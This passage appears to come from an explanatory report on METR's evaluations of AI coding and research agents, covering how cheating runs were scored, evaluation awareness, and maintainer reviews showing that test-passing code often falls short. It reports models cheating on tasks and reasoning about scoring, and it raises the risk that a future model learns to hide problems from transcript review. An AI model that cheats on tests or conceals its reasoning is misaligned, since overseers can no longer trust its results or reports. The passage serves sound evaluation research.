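METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a user who wants the task done properly, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. All three estimates also depend on whether METR noticed the cheating and on how the instructions were worded, which can affect how often a model cheats.

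METR considers none of the numbers robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. The final verdict therefore relied on judgement, even though the tasks and scoring were standardised.

The transcripts also contained much reasoning about the evaluation itself. Evaluation awareness may make a model look better behaved than it really is when the test measures conduct, and a model that thinks about how the scoring works may find a way to cheat on tests of ability.

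METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had not trained the model to make this reasoning look good. It warns that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it may only have learned to hide them. Transcript review would then miss these problems. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

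### Code that passes its tests

An agent can also pass an automatic test without cheating and still produce work that people would reject. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent had therefore saved some work, which a verdict of "not acceptable" does not show.

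A larger study followed in March 2026. In METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

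METR treated this 68% as the best achievable score. If 60 of 100 AI solutions pass the tests and the maintainers would accept 24, the adjusted score is 24 / 0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below the benchmark score of 60%. Across the five models, the average gap was 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

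The tests rarely failed valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of them. The benchmark's errors therefore seem mostly to favour the models. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work equally often whether a person or a model wrote it, which is plausible but hard to check.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly over time than the benchmark scores, but the difference was not significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

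Coding agents are trained on automatically checked rewards as well as human preferences, and METR gives the automatic rewards as a reason to expect them to do better on work that a program can score. In OpenAI's summarisation project, where training rewarded what raters liked, the raters gave a more favourable result than ROUGE, whereas automatic tests give the more favourable result for coding agents. In both cases, the more favourable measure is the one closest to the training reward, although METR's studies can't show how much of the gap comes from training.

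METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
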